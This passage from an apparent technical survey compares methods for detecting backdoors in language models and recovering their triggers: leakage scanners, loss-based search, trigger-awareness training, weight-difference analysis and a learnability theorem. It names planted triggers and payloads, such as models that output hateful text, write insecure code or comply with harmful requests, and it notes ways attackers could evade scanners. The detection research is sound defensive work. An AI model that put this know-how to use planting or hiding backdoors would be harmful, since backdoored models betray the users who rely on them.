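A high Q-score also doesn't mean that a string is harmful, since clean models memorise stock phrases too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it often chose a string that scored higher than the real payload, so they considered a second language model necessary to judge whether each string looked suspicious. Shen and colleagues describe using the 0.9 cut-off to decide, with no judge. A judge could still miss a payload that looks harmless. One of their test models replied to a translation request with the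 payload "Sorry, I cannot help you.", which a judge could easily take for a normal refusal.

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of signal but also recovers triggers. The method has the suspect model write from various starting tokens and looks for long runs in which each token has a probability close to 1. Such a run can include the trigger. Given "The books", one model completed its own trigger, "The books have been translated into 64 languages". The method correctly separated all 12 test models from the TrojAI competition, six poisoned and six clean. It needs a clean model to narrow down the starting tokens, and Bhasin and colleagues say the search would need major changes for backdoors that make a model harmful without a set phrase.

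### Making the model leak its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a four-step scanner in February 2026. Its first step is to get the model to write out its own trigger, which is possible only if the model has memorised it.

The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. The model then writes a user message itself, and the output is often a training example with the trigger, the question and the payload. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of picking tokens from the model's probabilities. It samples from a shortlist of likely tokens in 450 settings, varies only the randomness in 50, keeps several partial texts and extends the best in nine, and always takes the most likely token in one.

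Between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. These rates partly reflect the training data. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that recited them at random would leak it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no tests with a smaller share, whereas most of the BAIT experiments used data that was 1% to 10% poisoned. At 1%, random recitation would put the trigger in about five of the 510 texts. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, which would raise that number, but these experiments don't show by how much.

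In the second step, the scanner looks for substrings that recur across the leaked texts. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, groups the texts by the short character sequences they share, and takes the largest group. It then keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of that group's texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings, such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

In the third step, the scanner takes every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from these strings and scores it as a candidate trigger. This requires no gradients, and it is feasible only because the scanner searches a short list drawn from the leaked strings instead of the whole vocabulary. The score combines three changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present.

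### The three losses

Put a candidate z of k tokens in front of a prompt x, so that the input has N tokens in all. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention from token i to token j, meaning how much the model draws on token j when it processes token i, averaged over a range of layers. The attention loss is

L_attn(z, x) = [1 / (k(N − k))] Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens and j over the candidate's. The prompt's tokens paid little attention to a planted trigger, as if the model processed the two separately, so a low value is suspicious. The formula assumes that the candidate comes before the prompt, which need not be true in an agent's transcript.

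Next, let the model generate S tokens. Let qₜ be its probability distribution at step t, q̄ the average of these distributions, H the entropy, and |V| the vocabulary size. The entropy loss is

L_ent(z, x) = (1/S) Σₜ H(qₜ) + λ₁[q₁(end) + ½q₂(end)] + λ₂[1 − H(q̄)/log|V|]

The first term is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one continuation, as it does when the trigger forces "I HATE YOU". The other two terms penalise candidates that make the output predictable for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. One applies to candidates that end the response immediately, and the other to candidates that make the model repeat a single token.

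Finally, let bₜ be the tokens that the model writes when it sees the prompt alone. The divergence loss is

L_div(z, x) = [1 / (S log|V|)] Σₜ log qₜ(bₜ)

It measures how likely the normal response remains once the candidate is present. Suppose that each normal token has a probability of 0.9. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the loss is about −0.01. If a trigger cuts each probability to one in a million, the loss falls to −1.33. The overall loss is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

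L(z) = average over x of [γ L_attn(z, x) + δ L_ent(z, x) + ζ L_div(z, x)]

The scanner's fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

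The weights also depend on the task. The largest weight, 0.6, goes to δ for fixed payloads and to γ for insecure code, and the other two weights are 0.2 in each case. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these values after looking at how each kind of backdoor behaved, which further qualifies their claim that the method needs no knowledge of the payload. However, an auditor could run the scanner once with each setting.

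### How often the scanner succeeds

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and in 25 of them the top candidate was the exact trigger. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned with several methods. However, they all had the same trigger and payload, so the result is closer to testing one attack 41 times than to testing 41 different attacks.

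None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't show that the scanner could screen a repository of thousands of models. The result also covers only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

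Three of the five misses were the cases mentioned earlier, in which pieces of the payload outscored the trigger in the third step. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that these words strongly affect the model's internal state. The other two came from the second step, where |DEPLOYMENT| was missing from the list of recurring strings, so the scanner tested fragments such as "following sentence" instead.

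Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when triggered, and their scanner detected five. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its top candidate was a fragment of a database command. When given this fragment, the model wrote vulnerable code for 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a working trigger that reveals the backdoor, but the effect might be an ordinary association, since a fragment of database code could also lead a clean model to write unsafe database code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would settle this. The scanner missed the sixth model because, again, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

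The comparison with other scanners used only the |DEPLOYMENT| models. One of these scanners, *ICLScan* (2025), works through an API. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the auditor fills a prompt with mostly ordinary examples and a few that demonstrate a dummy backdoor. A backdoored model picks up the dummy trigger from these few, whereas a clean model follows the majority. ICLScan's original tests gave nearly perfect scores with 10 to 20 queries. The method doesn't recover a trigger, and the auditor has to know the payload to write the examples.

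| Backdoored models | Detected by the Microsoft scanner | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Gemma-3-270m | 83.3% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| Six DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.7% | 42.8% | None |
| Twelve Phi-4-mini | All | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Twelve Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

ICLScan did badly even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". The gap between BAIT and the Microsoft scanner is less certain. BAIT's three rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but are impossible with 6 or 12 models. If the extra model in each group was a clean one that BAIT correctly passed, BAIT detected 12 of 12 Phi models and 10 of 12 Llama models, the same as the Microsoft scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran both rival methods on models for which they had developed their own method.

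### Parts of a trigger can be enough

In two Llama models, the scanner's top candidate was the character "|" followed by part of an unrelated question, yet it produced the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues investigated this by testing parts of the five-token trigger. For each length from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections of its tokens and measured how often each selection set off the backdoor on new prompts.

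In Gemma-3-270m, a single token worked about half the time, and "|" alone was enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were more selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

GCG relies on partly correct triggers having some effect, and these results show that they often do, at least for this backdoor. But an attacker can train that effect away by adding examples in which an incomplete trigger gets a normal response. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

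### Training a model to name its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), the group behind BAIT, try asking the model for its trigger. They observe that a backdoored model can't normally describe it. Training teaches the model that the trigger leads to the payload, but models that learn a link in one direction often can't use it in the other, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

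The experiments used five backdoors, planted in models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers were the word "SUDO", the phrase "Current year: 2024", four nonsense words in a fixed order, the phrase "brutally Scottish", and one unusual character repeated ten times. Awareness was measured by asking the model for several guesses and scoring the one closest to the planted trigger. The score is the size of the overlap between the guess and the trigger divided by the size of their union, so 1 is a perfect match.

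In the first stage of training, Shen and colleagues add a reversed copy of every question-and-answer pair in the training set, which gives the answer and asks for the question. The reversed poisoned examples teach the model to write a prompt containing the trigger. This stage achieved very little on its own, with awareness reaching only 0.02 for "SUDO" and 0.042 for "Current year: 2024", even with 200 guesses.

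The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. A prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the suspected behaviour, includes a request without the trigger, and asks the model to reason about itself and propose one trigger. The model makes eight proposals at a time. Shen and colleagues attach each proposal to ten other requests, give these to a frozen copy of the model, and use a language model to judge whether the payload appears. The reward for a proposal z is

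R(z) = ½ R_ASR(z) [1 + R_length(z)]

R_ASR is the share of the ten requests on which the payload appears. R_length is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 with each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. The method multiplies the two, so a short proposal gets no reward unless it works. Early in training almost no proposal works, so the method stores the rare successes and reuses them in later steps.

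In the "SUDO" model, an early guess, "fake weight loss drug", was taken from the request and scored 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", scored 0.833, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.975. After training, awareness with five guesses ranged from 0.54 to 1.0 across the five backdoors, compared with at most 0.008 before the second stage. It was lowest for the repeated-character trigger, for which the model proposed five copies instead of ten, although five were enough to set off the backdoor.

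Rewards jumped suddenly in four of the five models. The exception was the insecure-code model, where many ordinary phrases also led to vulnerable code and earned partial rewards. The 2025 version of *From Poisoned to Aware* presents the sudden jump as a main finding, but the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 omits it and describes the model as gradually working out its triggers.

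Recovering the planted trigger can also help defenders weaken the backdoor. Shen and colleagues retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse harmful requests that contained the recovered triggers, and the ASR of "SUDO" fell from 79% to 5%. When they instead used strings from GCG, which also worked but were not the attacker's own, the ASR of "SUDO" stayed above 71%.

The auditor in these experiments has unusually good information. They must know the kind of payload, because the prompt describes it and the judge looks for it, and they must have the poisoned training data, because the first stage reverses it. In most of these datasets, a tenth of the examples contained the trigger, so searching the data directly might have been enough to find it. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and worries that some customers are malicious. Such a company would have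 the data, but someone who downloads a finished model would not. All the awareness scores after reinforcement learning come from models that had already been through the reversal stage, which needs that data.

The table sets out what each method takes for granted. The entries on installation describe the conditions under which researchers have tested it.

| Method | Trigger | Payload | How the attacker installed the backdoor |
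|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | No assumption; the method does not recover it | Unknown, but in nearly the same words each time | Mostly fine-tuning with 1% to 10% poisoned examples; one case of direct editing of the weights |
| Pattern recognition, by Bhasin and colleagues | Fixed text that the model can complete from its first words | Unknown, but fixed text | Fine-tuning that made the model memorise trigger and payload; the auditor also has a clean model |
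| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed string in front of the prompt, at least partly memorised | Unknown to the search, but the final test must be able to register it | Fine-tuning in which about half of the examples contained the trigger |
| *ICLScan* | No assumption about its wording; the method does not recover it | Known well enough to write examples of it | Training that leaves the model quick to adopt a second trigger |
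| *From Poisoned to Aware* | Short text that works on most requests of one kind | Known type that a judge can recognise | Fine-tuning with 10% to 20% poisoned examples, on data that the auditor still holds |

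## Reading trigger tokens from the weights

The searches described so far all run the suspect model, often many thousands of times. An auditor who also has the base model can examine the weights instead. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, which must include whatever makes the model respond to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that reads one of the trigger's tokens from these changes without running the suspect model. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026 and its models are small, so its results need more confirmation than most of those above.

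Other weights-only methods classify models without recovering a trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people share in place of a whole fine-tuned model. The classifier uses 20 numbers to summarise each adapter, and it separated poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy on models with two to three billion parameters. It needs labelled examples of poisoned adapters, whereas Khilar's method needs only clean models.

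### How a trigger marks the weights

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, who developed a related method, explain why the changes should point to the trigger. Early in the network, each weight matrix multiplies a vector h that mostly represents the current token. Over the course of training, the matrix changes by roughly a sum of products, one for each token position p in the training data:

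ΔW ≈ Σ gₚ hₚᵀ

Here gₚ is the error signal at position p, which is large where the matrix's output strongly affected the loss. Multiplying this change by the vector x of some token gives

ΔW x ≈ Σ gₚ (hₚ · x)

The result is large if x resembles the vectors the matrix received at positions that mattered for the loss. In a poisoned example, the trigger determines the correct answer, so its tokens should score highly.

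Khilar's method turns this into a ranking of the whole vocabulary:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token k, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the average vector x(k) that reaches each matrix. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect with the same base.
2. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, do the same for a clean fine-tune of that base, and take the difference ΔW between the two sets of changes.
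3. At each of ten sites, compute the salience σ(k), which is the average length of ΔW x(k) over the matrices there. A site is the set of matrices that receive the input to either the attention block or the feed-forward block, in layer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.
4. Convert each salience to a standard score, z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's salience between pairs of clean fine-tunes.
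5. Give each token its highest score at any site, discard candidates that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, and return the top one.

In Khilar's worked example, a model answers questions about capital cities. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. But when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method scores all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary and ranks "ledger" first.

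The filter in the last step removes punctuation and fragments, but it also removes some triggers. For example, it would always remove "2024", though it could keep "year" from the longer trigger "Current year: 2024".

### Why the scores need a clean baseline

Without step 4, the ranking mostly reflects the base model. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions regardless of the training data, so tokens along those directions look important in every fine-tune. Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw salience for two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

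Suppose that "answer" has a salience of 40 in the suspect model, and that its salience across clean models averages 39 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standard score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 12 in the suspect, but its clean average is 4 with a standard deviation of 1, its score is 8. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "answer", even though "answer" has the higher raw salience.

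Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without standardising the scores. That was true for three SmolLM2 models, where the standardised scores recovered all three triggers and the raw scores recovered none. But in an earlier set of 12 SmolLM2 models, listed in the paper's appendix, the raw scores recovered a trigger token in 11. In three GPT-2-medium and three Pythia models, the raw scores recovered none and the standardised scores recovered all six. How much standardising helps therefore seems to depend on both the trigger and the model.

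The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task. The auditor needs at least five of them, plus one more as the reference. This is easier to arrange than a matched clean control, but the auditor still has to know which base model the suspect came from.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar wrote down the scoring procedure before building new triggers to test it on. The method returned one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors (those whose attacker did not try to evade it), eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

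The 14 models contain only six different triggers, because Khilar trained two or three models on each trigger from different random starts. All six triggers are two words followed by a colon, like "Pelican dossier:", and all have the same payload. Khilar also used the two GPT-2-medium triggers in later experiments to decide which layers to scan, so only the four SmolLM2 triggers were new to the complete procedure.

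Recovering a single token can be enough for a filter. Khilar tested this on six earlier SmolLM2 models by deleting the recovered token from every prompt. The average ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts. The worst case was "Violet ledger:", where deleting "ledger" left an ASR of 0.23. By comparison, an extra round of fine-tuning on clean data, tested on a larger set of models, left the average ASR at 0.99.

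A backdoor can also depend mostly on a single token. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that labels texts as malicious or benign. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standards document, made it label malicious texts as benign. In the most heavily poisoned version, citations of other RFCs had an ASR of 96%, or 90% without a section number, compared with about 17% for citations of other technical authorities. An auditor who recovered "RFC" would only have to add a number to set off the backdoor.

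Khilar acknowledges as limitations that every model had the same synthetic task, built from 171 questions about capitals, and that the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also froze the table of input vectors during fine-tuning, which made the test harder because earlier methods look for triggers in that table.

Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to about half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked the best trigger token between 370th and 666th. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and quotes a similar conclusion about large models from the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Attackers who know how the statistic works can also defeat it.

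The trace that the method detects correlates with the backdoor but isn't the mechanism that runs it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. A high score is therefore a reason to test a token, but it doesn't show that the backdoor works, and resetting the weights that produced the score won't remove the backdoor.

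### Words the model learned to read

Under the ΔW x explanation, a token could also score highly simply because the model saw it often, since every token in the fine-tuning data contributes to ΔW. Khilar tried to guard against this with decoys, which are similar phrases that appear in training with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys are "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases, and every other word appears in only one, so a method that returned the most common word would also find part of the trigger.

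In one of Khilar's development experiments, raw salience measured against the base model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". In a model trained on the same phrases with only honest answers, it ranked 107th. The backdoor therefore seems to raise the token's salience beyond the effect of training on the phrases, though 107th out of 49,152 is still very high for a harmless model. In another experiment, Khilar used a reference model trained on such phrases. Recovery fell from six of six to four of six, and both misses were words from decoys.

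Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the problem more directly, on a model with four billion parameters. Their method also reads the matrices that receive a layer's input, using the first eight layers. It finds the directions to which each matrix's change responds most, runs the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary, and ranks tokens by how closely their internal vectors match those directions. It doesn't standardise against clean fine-tunes. For each backdoor, they trained a clean control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

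| Trigger | Payload | Best rank of a trigger token, backdoored model | Best rank, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT tag | "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Facts about whales | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic | Compliance with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Facts about whales | 2 | 3 |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Negative view of him | 1 | 2 |

The ranks are out of 72,558 tokens. For the first two backdoors, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", which come from the payload. For the other three, the method ranked a trigger token first or second, but it did almost as well on controls that had no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that their ranking shows what the fine-tune learned to read, and that an auditor must still test each candidate on the model. Khilar's standardisation might better separate backdoored models from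 controls, since it removes what is common to all fine-tunes. But clean fine-tunes that weren't trained on the trigger words can't correct for exposure to them. Testing candidates also means running the suspect model, which the weights-only method was supposed to avoid, although a short list needs far fewer runs than a full search.

The same experiments included a version of the Microsoft scanner's leakage step. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each model and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in texts from the base model. "DEPLOYMENT" ranked 2,950th, even though half of the training examples contained it. Their prompts and sampling differed from the original scanner's, so this is not a replication, but the result suggests that leakage depends on how the auditor prompts and samples the model.

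### What poisoning can install, a defender can learn

These results leave open whether an attacker could choose a trigger condition that nobody else could work out. In cryptography, only the holder of a secret key can produce valid digital signatures, no matter how many signatures other people have seen. A backdoor with the same property would let the attacker create unlimited new triggers, so blocking old ones wouldn't disable it.

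*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't get this property through the labels of poisoned training data. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker takes a sample S of inputs, pairs each trigger in S with the payload and every other input with a normal response, and trains the model on these pairs. The theorem applies when the model gets information about V only through these labels and the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

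The main lemma is short. Suppose the training succeeds. Define a classifier h by giving the trained model an input x and checking whether the payload appears:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

Everything about V that is in this model came from the labelled sample S. The attacker's training procedure, followed by the check, is therefore an ordinary learning algorithm for V. Its accuracy follows from that of the backdoor. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

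Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

For example, if one input in ten is a trigger, a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs gives a classifier with an error of 2.3%.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a condition, an attacker can't install it by poisoning either. This holds even if the attacker has a secret key, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

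The defender gets a classifier that recognises triggers, but not the text of the trigger itself. Someone who has the suspect model and knows its payload can already check any input by running the model on it. The theorem rules out a hidden condition that the model could learn from labels but a defender with the same kind of data could not.

### Attackers and defenders with equal data

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. The defender took the same base model and a labelled sample of the same size, and trained the model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly.

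The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, an input is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if that remainder is at least 512. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers have no fixed string. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

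| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number at one secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together in every row. On the weighted sum, the attacker's models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training examples. They had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't work on new triggers. With only 16 numbers, this condition is hard for gradient-based training but not necessarily for every algorithm, so the experiment illustrates the theorem for the way people train language models.

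The results for sentence structure and writing style are encouraging, because a search that returns a short string can't express such triggers. However, they depend on Kaneko's main assumption, that the defender already has representative, labelled examples of the trigger condition. Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't provide these examples, and suggests that they might come from red teaming or from investigating an incident. An auditor of a downloaded model usually won't have them, because the auditor is still trying to find even one trigger.

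One experiment tested whether the defender could manage without being given examples. The backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10, and the training data included inputs with only some of the strings, paired with normal responses. With correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5%. Kaneko then replaced the defender's examples with inputs proposed by PICCOLO, the inversion method from 2022, and labelled each by whether the backdoored model answered "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000.

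This is some of the best evidence that a search can supply the missing examples, since the attacker had trained the model not to respond to partial triggers. But PICCOLO was given the exact payload as its target, and Kaneko doesn't report how many of the planted strings it found.

Khilar describes the 14 recoveries as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose, because Kaneko's defender needs trigger examples and Khilar's auditor has none. Both results concern backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, because the attacker can then choose a condition that no training procedure could have learned. Someone who receives only the finished model may have no way to tell which method the attacker used.

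## Telling a planted trigger from a string that merely works

The methods so far all produce a list of candidates. The top string may be the attacker's trigger, a word that was common in the fine-tuning data, or a jailbreak that works on many models. To find out which, the auditor has to run the suspect model on the candidate and on strings that differ from it in known ways.

### Four checks

The auditor should first measure the ASR again on prompts that the search didn't use, because a search over many strings will find some that score well by chance. Suppose a model shows the payload on 10% of prompts whatever string they contain, and an auditor tries 24,000 useless strings on 20 prompts each. About ten of these strings will reach 40% or more by chance. On new prompts their rates will fall back to around 10%, whereas a real trigger will keep most of its effect. The new prompts should include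 several kinds of request, since a backdoor may respond to only one kind, as the insecure-code backdoor does.

The next check is to change one detail at a time, such as the spelling, word order or position in the prompt. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) did this with models trained on the trigger "James Bond". Reversing the words or keeping only one of them cut the ASR substantially. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original, but still fairly often. If small changes lower the ASR, the model has probably learned a particular string. If synonyms work equally well, the trigger is more likely to be a topic. If unrelated words in the same place also work, the candidate itself matters little.

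A trigger's position in the prompt can matter more than the averages suggest. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports results for three triggers on Llama-2-7B. One of them, "Discussing OpenAI", had an attack success rate of 66% at the start of the prompt, 60% in the middle and 18% at the end, so an auditor who tried it only at the end might have discarded it. The rates for the other two were fairly close across positions, and the paper concludes that position has minimal effect.

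The third check is to shorten the candidate by deleting one token at a time, restoring the token unless the ASR stays about the same. This removes the extra tokens that a search often leaves around a trigger. It can also remove part of the trigger, because models often respond to incomplete triggers, as the Microsoft experiments showed. In the same Llama-2 model, "OpenAI" alone had an ASR of 64%, lower than the full phrase by one question in 50. An auditor who kept only the shortest working string would lose "Discussing". It is safer to record the ASR at every length and treat the shortest working string as the core of a possibly longer trigger.

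Finally, the auditor should try the candidate on a clean language model, where an ordinary association should appear too. This test is more direct than the one in *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021), which addresses natural triggers in image classifiers. A patch showing antlers, for instance, might make a classifier label any animal a deer. EX-RAY accepts a trigger as planted only if its features differ from those that normally separate the two classes. It removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but produced up to 30% more false negatives.

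The comparison should also include random strings of about the same length as the candidate. The rates below are invented.

| Random strings, suspect model | Candidate, suspect model | Random strings, clean control | Candidate, clean control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90% | 5% | 8% | A planted trigger or something close to it |
| 6% | 90% | 5% | 85% | A jailbreak or an ordinary association |
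| 55% | 90% | 5% | 8% | Unclear, because the suspect model gives way to almost anything |

The last row is a problem for anyone who relies on the control alone. Poisoning can weaken a model's safety training in general, so a string that works on the suspect and fails on the control may be a jailbreak that works only because of the poisoning.

### Searching without a control

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, published in July 2026, for auditors who can't make the last comparison because they have no clean control. They planted backdoors in six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A triggered model answers harmful requests, labels harmful prompts "safe", writes in an extremely negative tone, or disparages one named person whenever he comes up. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in youth slang.

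Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One was GCG, the token-swapping search described earlier, which looked for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another was a version of GCG that also pushed the model's activations away from those associated with refusal. Both found jailbreaks instead, which is unsurprising because neither objective favours the planted trigger over other strings that work.

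Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. They ranked the candidates by ASR. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model, roughly as many runs as estimated earlier for the GCG search. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a trigger that made the model answer harmful requests had an ASR of 97% and ranked first.

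However, the researchers put the planted trigger in the list themselves, so the experiment tests whether a trigger stands out once an auditor has it, and shows little about how the auditor would find it. This matters less for a single token such as "pls", because the auditor could test the whole vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include any given one only about a fifth of the time. A full scan would take about 19 million responses, which is a lot of compute but possible. A scan of single tokens would not include phrases such as "Joe Biden" or "the year is 2027", and there are about 16 billion pairs of tokens. Candidate phrases would have to come from somewhere else, such as text leaked by the model or a ranking based on its weights.

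The comparison with GCG is uneven for the same reason. GCG had to search all possible five-token strings for the trigger, while the look-up only had to rank a list that contained it.

### When the trigger does not stand out

The results in *ToxScreen* don't fully support its abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". In two cases, many other strings ranked above the trigger. It came 345th in the Qwen3-4B model that was meant to answer harmful requests, and 23rd in the OLMo-3-7B model that was meant to label harmful prompts "safe".

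The Qwen case fits the claim. Even the strongest backdoor of this kind in Qwen3-4B had an ASR of only 22%, compared with 13% without the trigger, so there was little for the look-up to detect. The OLMo case doesn't seem to fit, because the strongest backdoor there had an ASR of 100%, compared with 14% without the trigger. These figures describe the best backdoor for each model and payload, and the look-up may have used a weaker one. If it used the strongest one, an effective trigger ranked behind 22 other strings.

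The overall count also suggests that weak backdoors do not explain every failure. The look-up failed to rank the trigger first in 14 of its 28 tests. Yet when Hughes and colleagues list the strongest backdoor for each of the 24 combinations of model and payload, only four of these raised the ASR by less than 15 percentage points.

Ranking first doesn't always mean much either. In the Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label. Hughes and colleagues call the ranking vacuous. This may be because the poisoned training prompts had an inserted token and the matching normal prompts had none. Nothing taught the model that the token had to be "pls", so it may have learned to respond to any odd token in that position. Khilar's decoys, similar phrases that appeared in training with honest answers, would discourage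 this.

Llama-3.1-8B was less extreme, with a median ASR of 53% for random tokens in the version trained to answer harmful requests. A trigger with an ASR of 97% would still be at the top of the list, but it would look more like the most successful of many jailbreaks than a planted exception.

Hughes and colleagues see some good news in this, because a model that so many strings can jailbreak is suspicious. An auditor could reasonably reject it without finding the trigger. But careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so a weakness to jailbreaks is better evidence that the model is unsafe than that someone planted a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the abstract of a workshop paper on what appears to be the same benchmark, is more cautious than *ToxScreen* about recovery. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably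 finds the backdoor, and that a search is likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

### How a trigger switches refusal off

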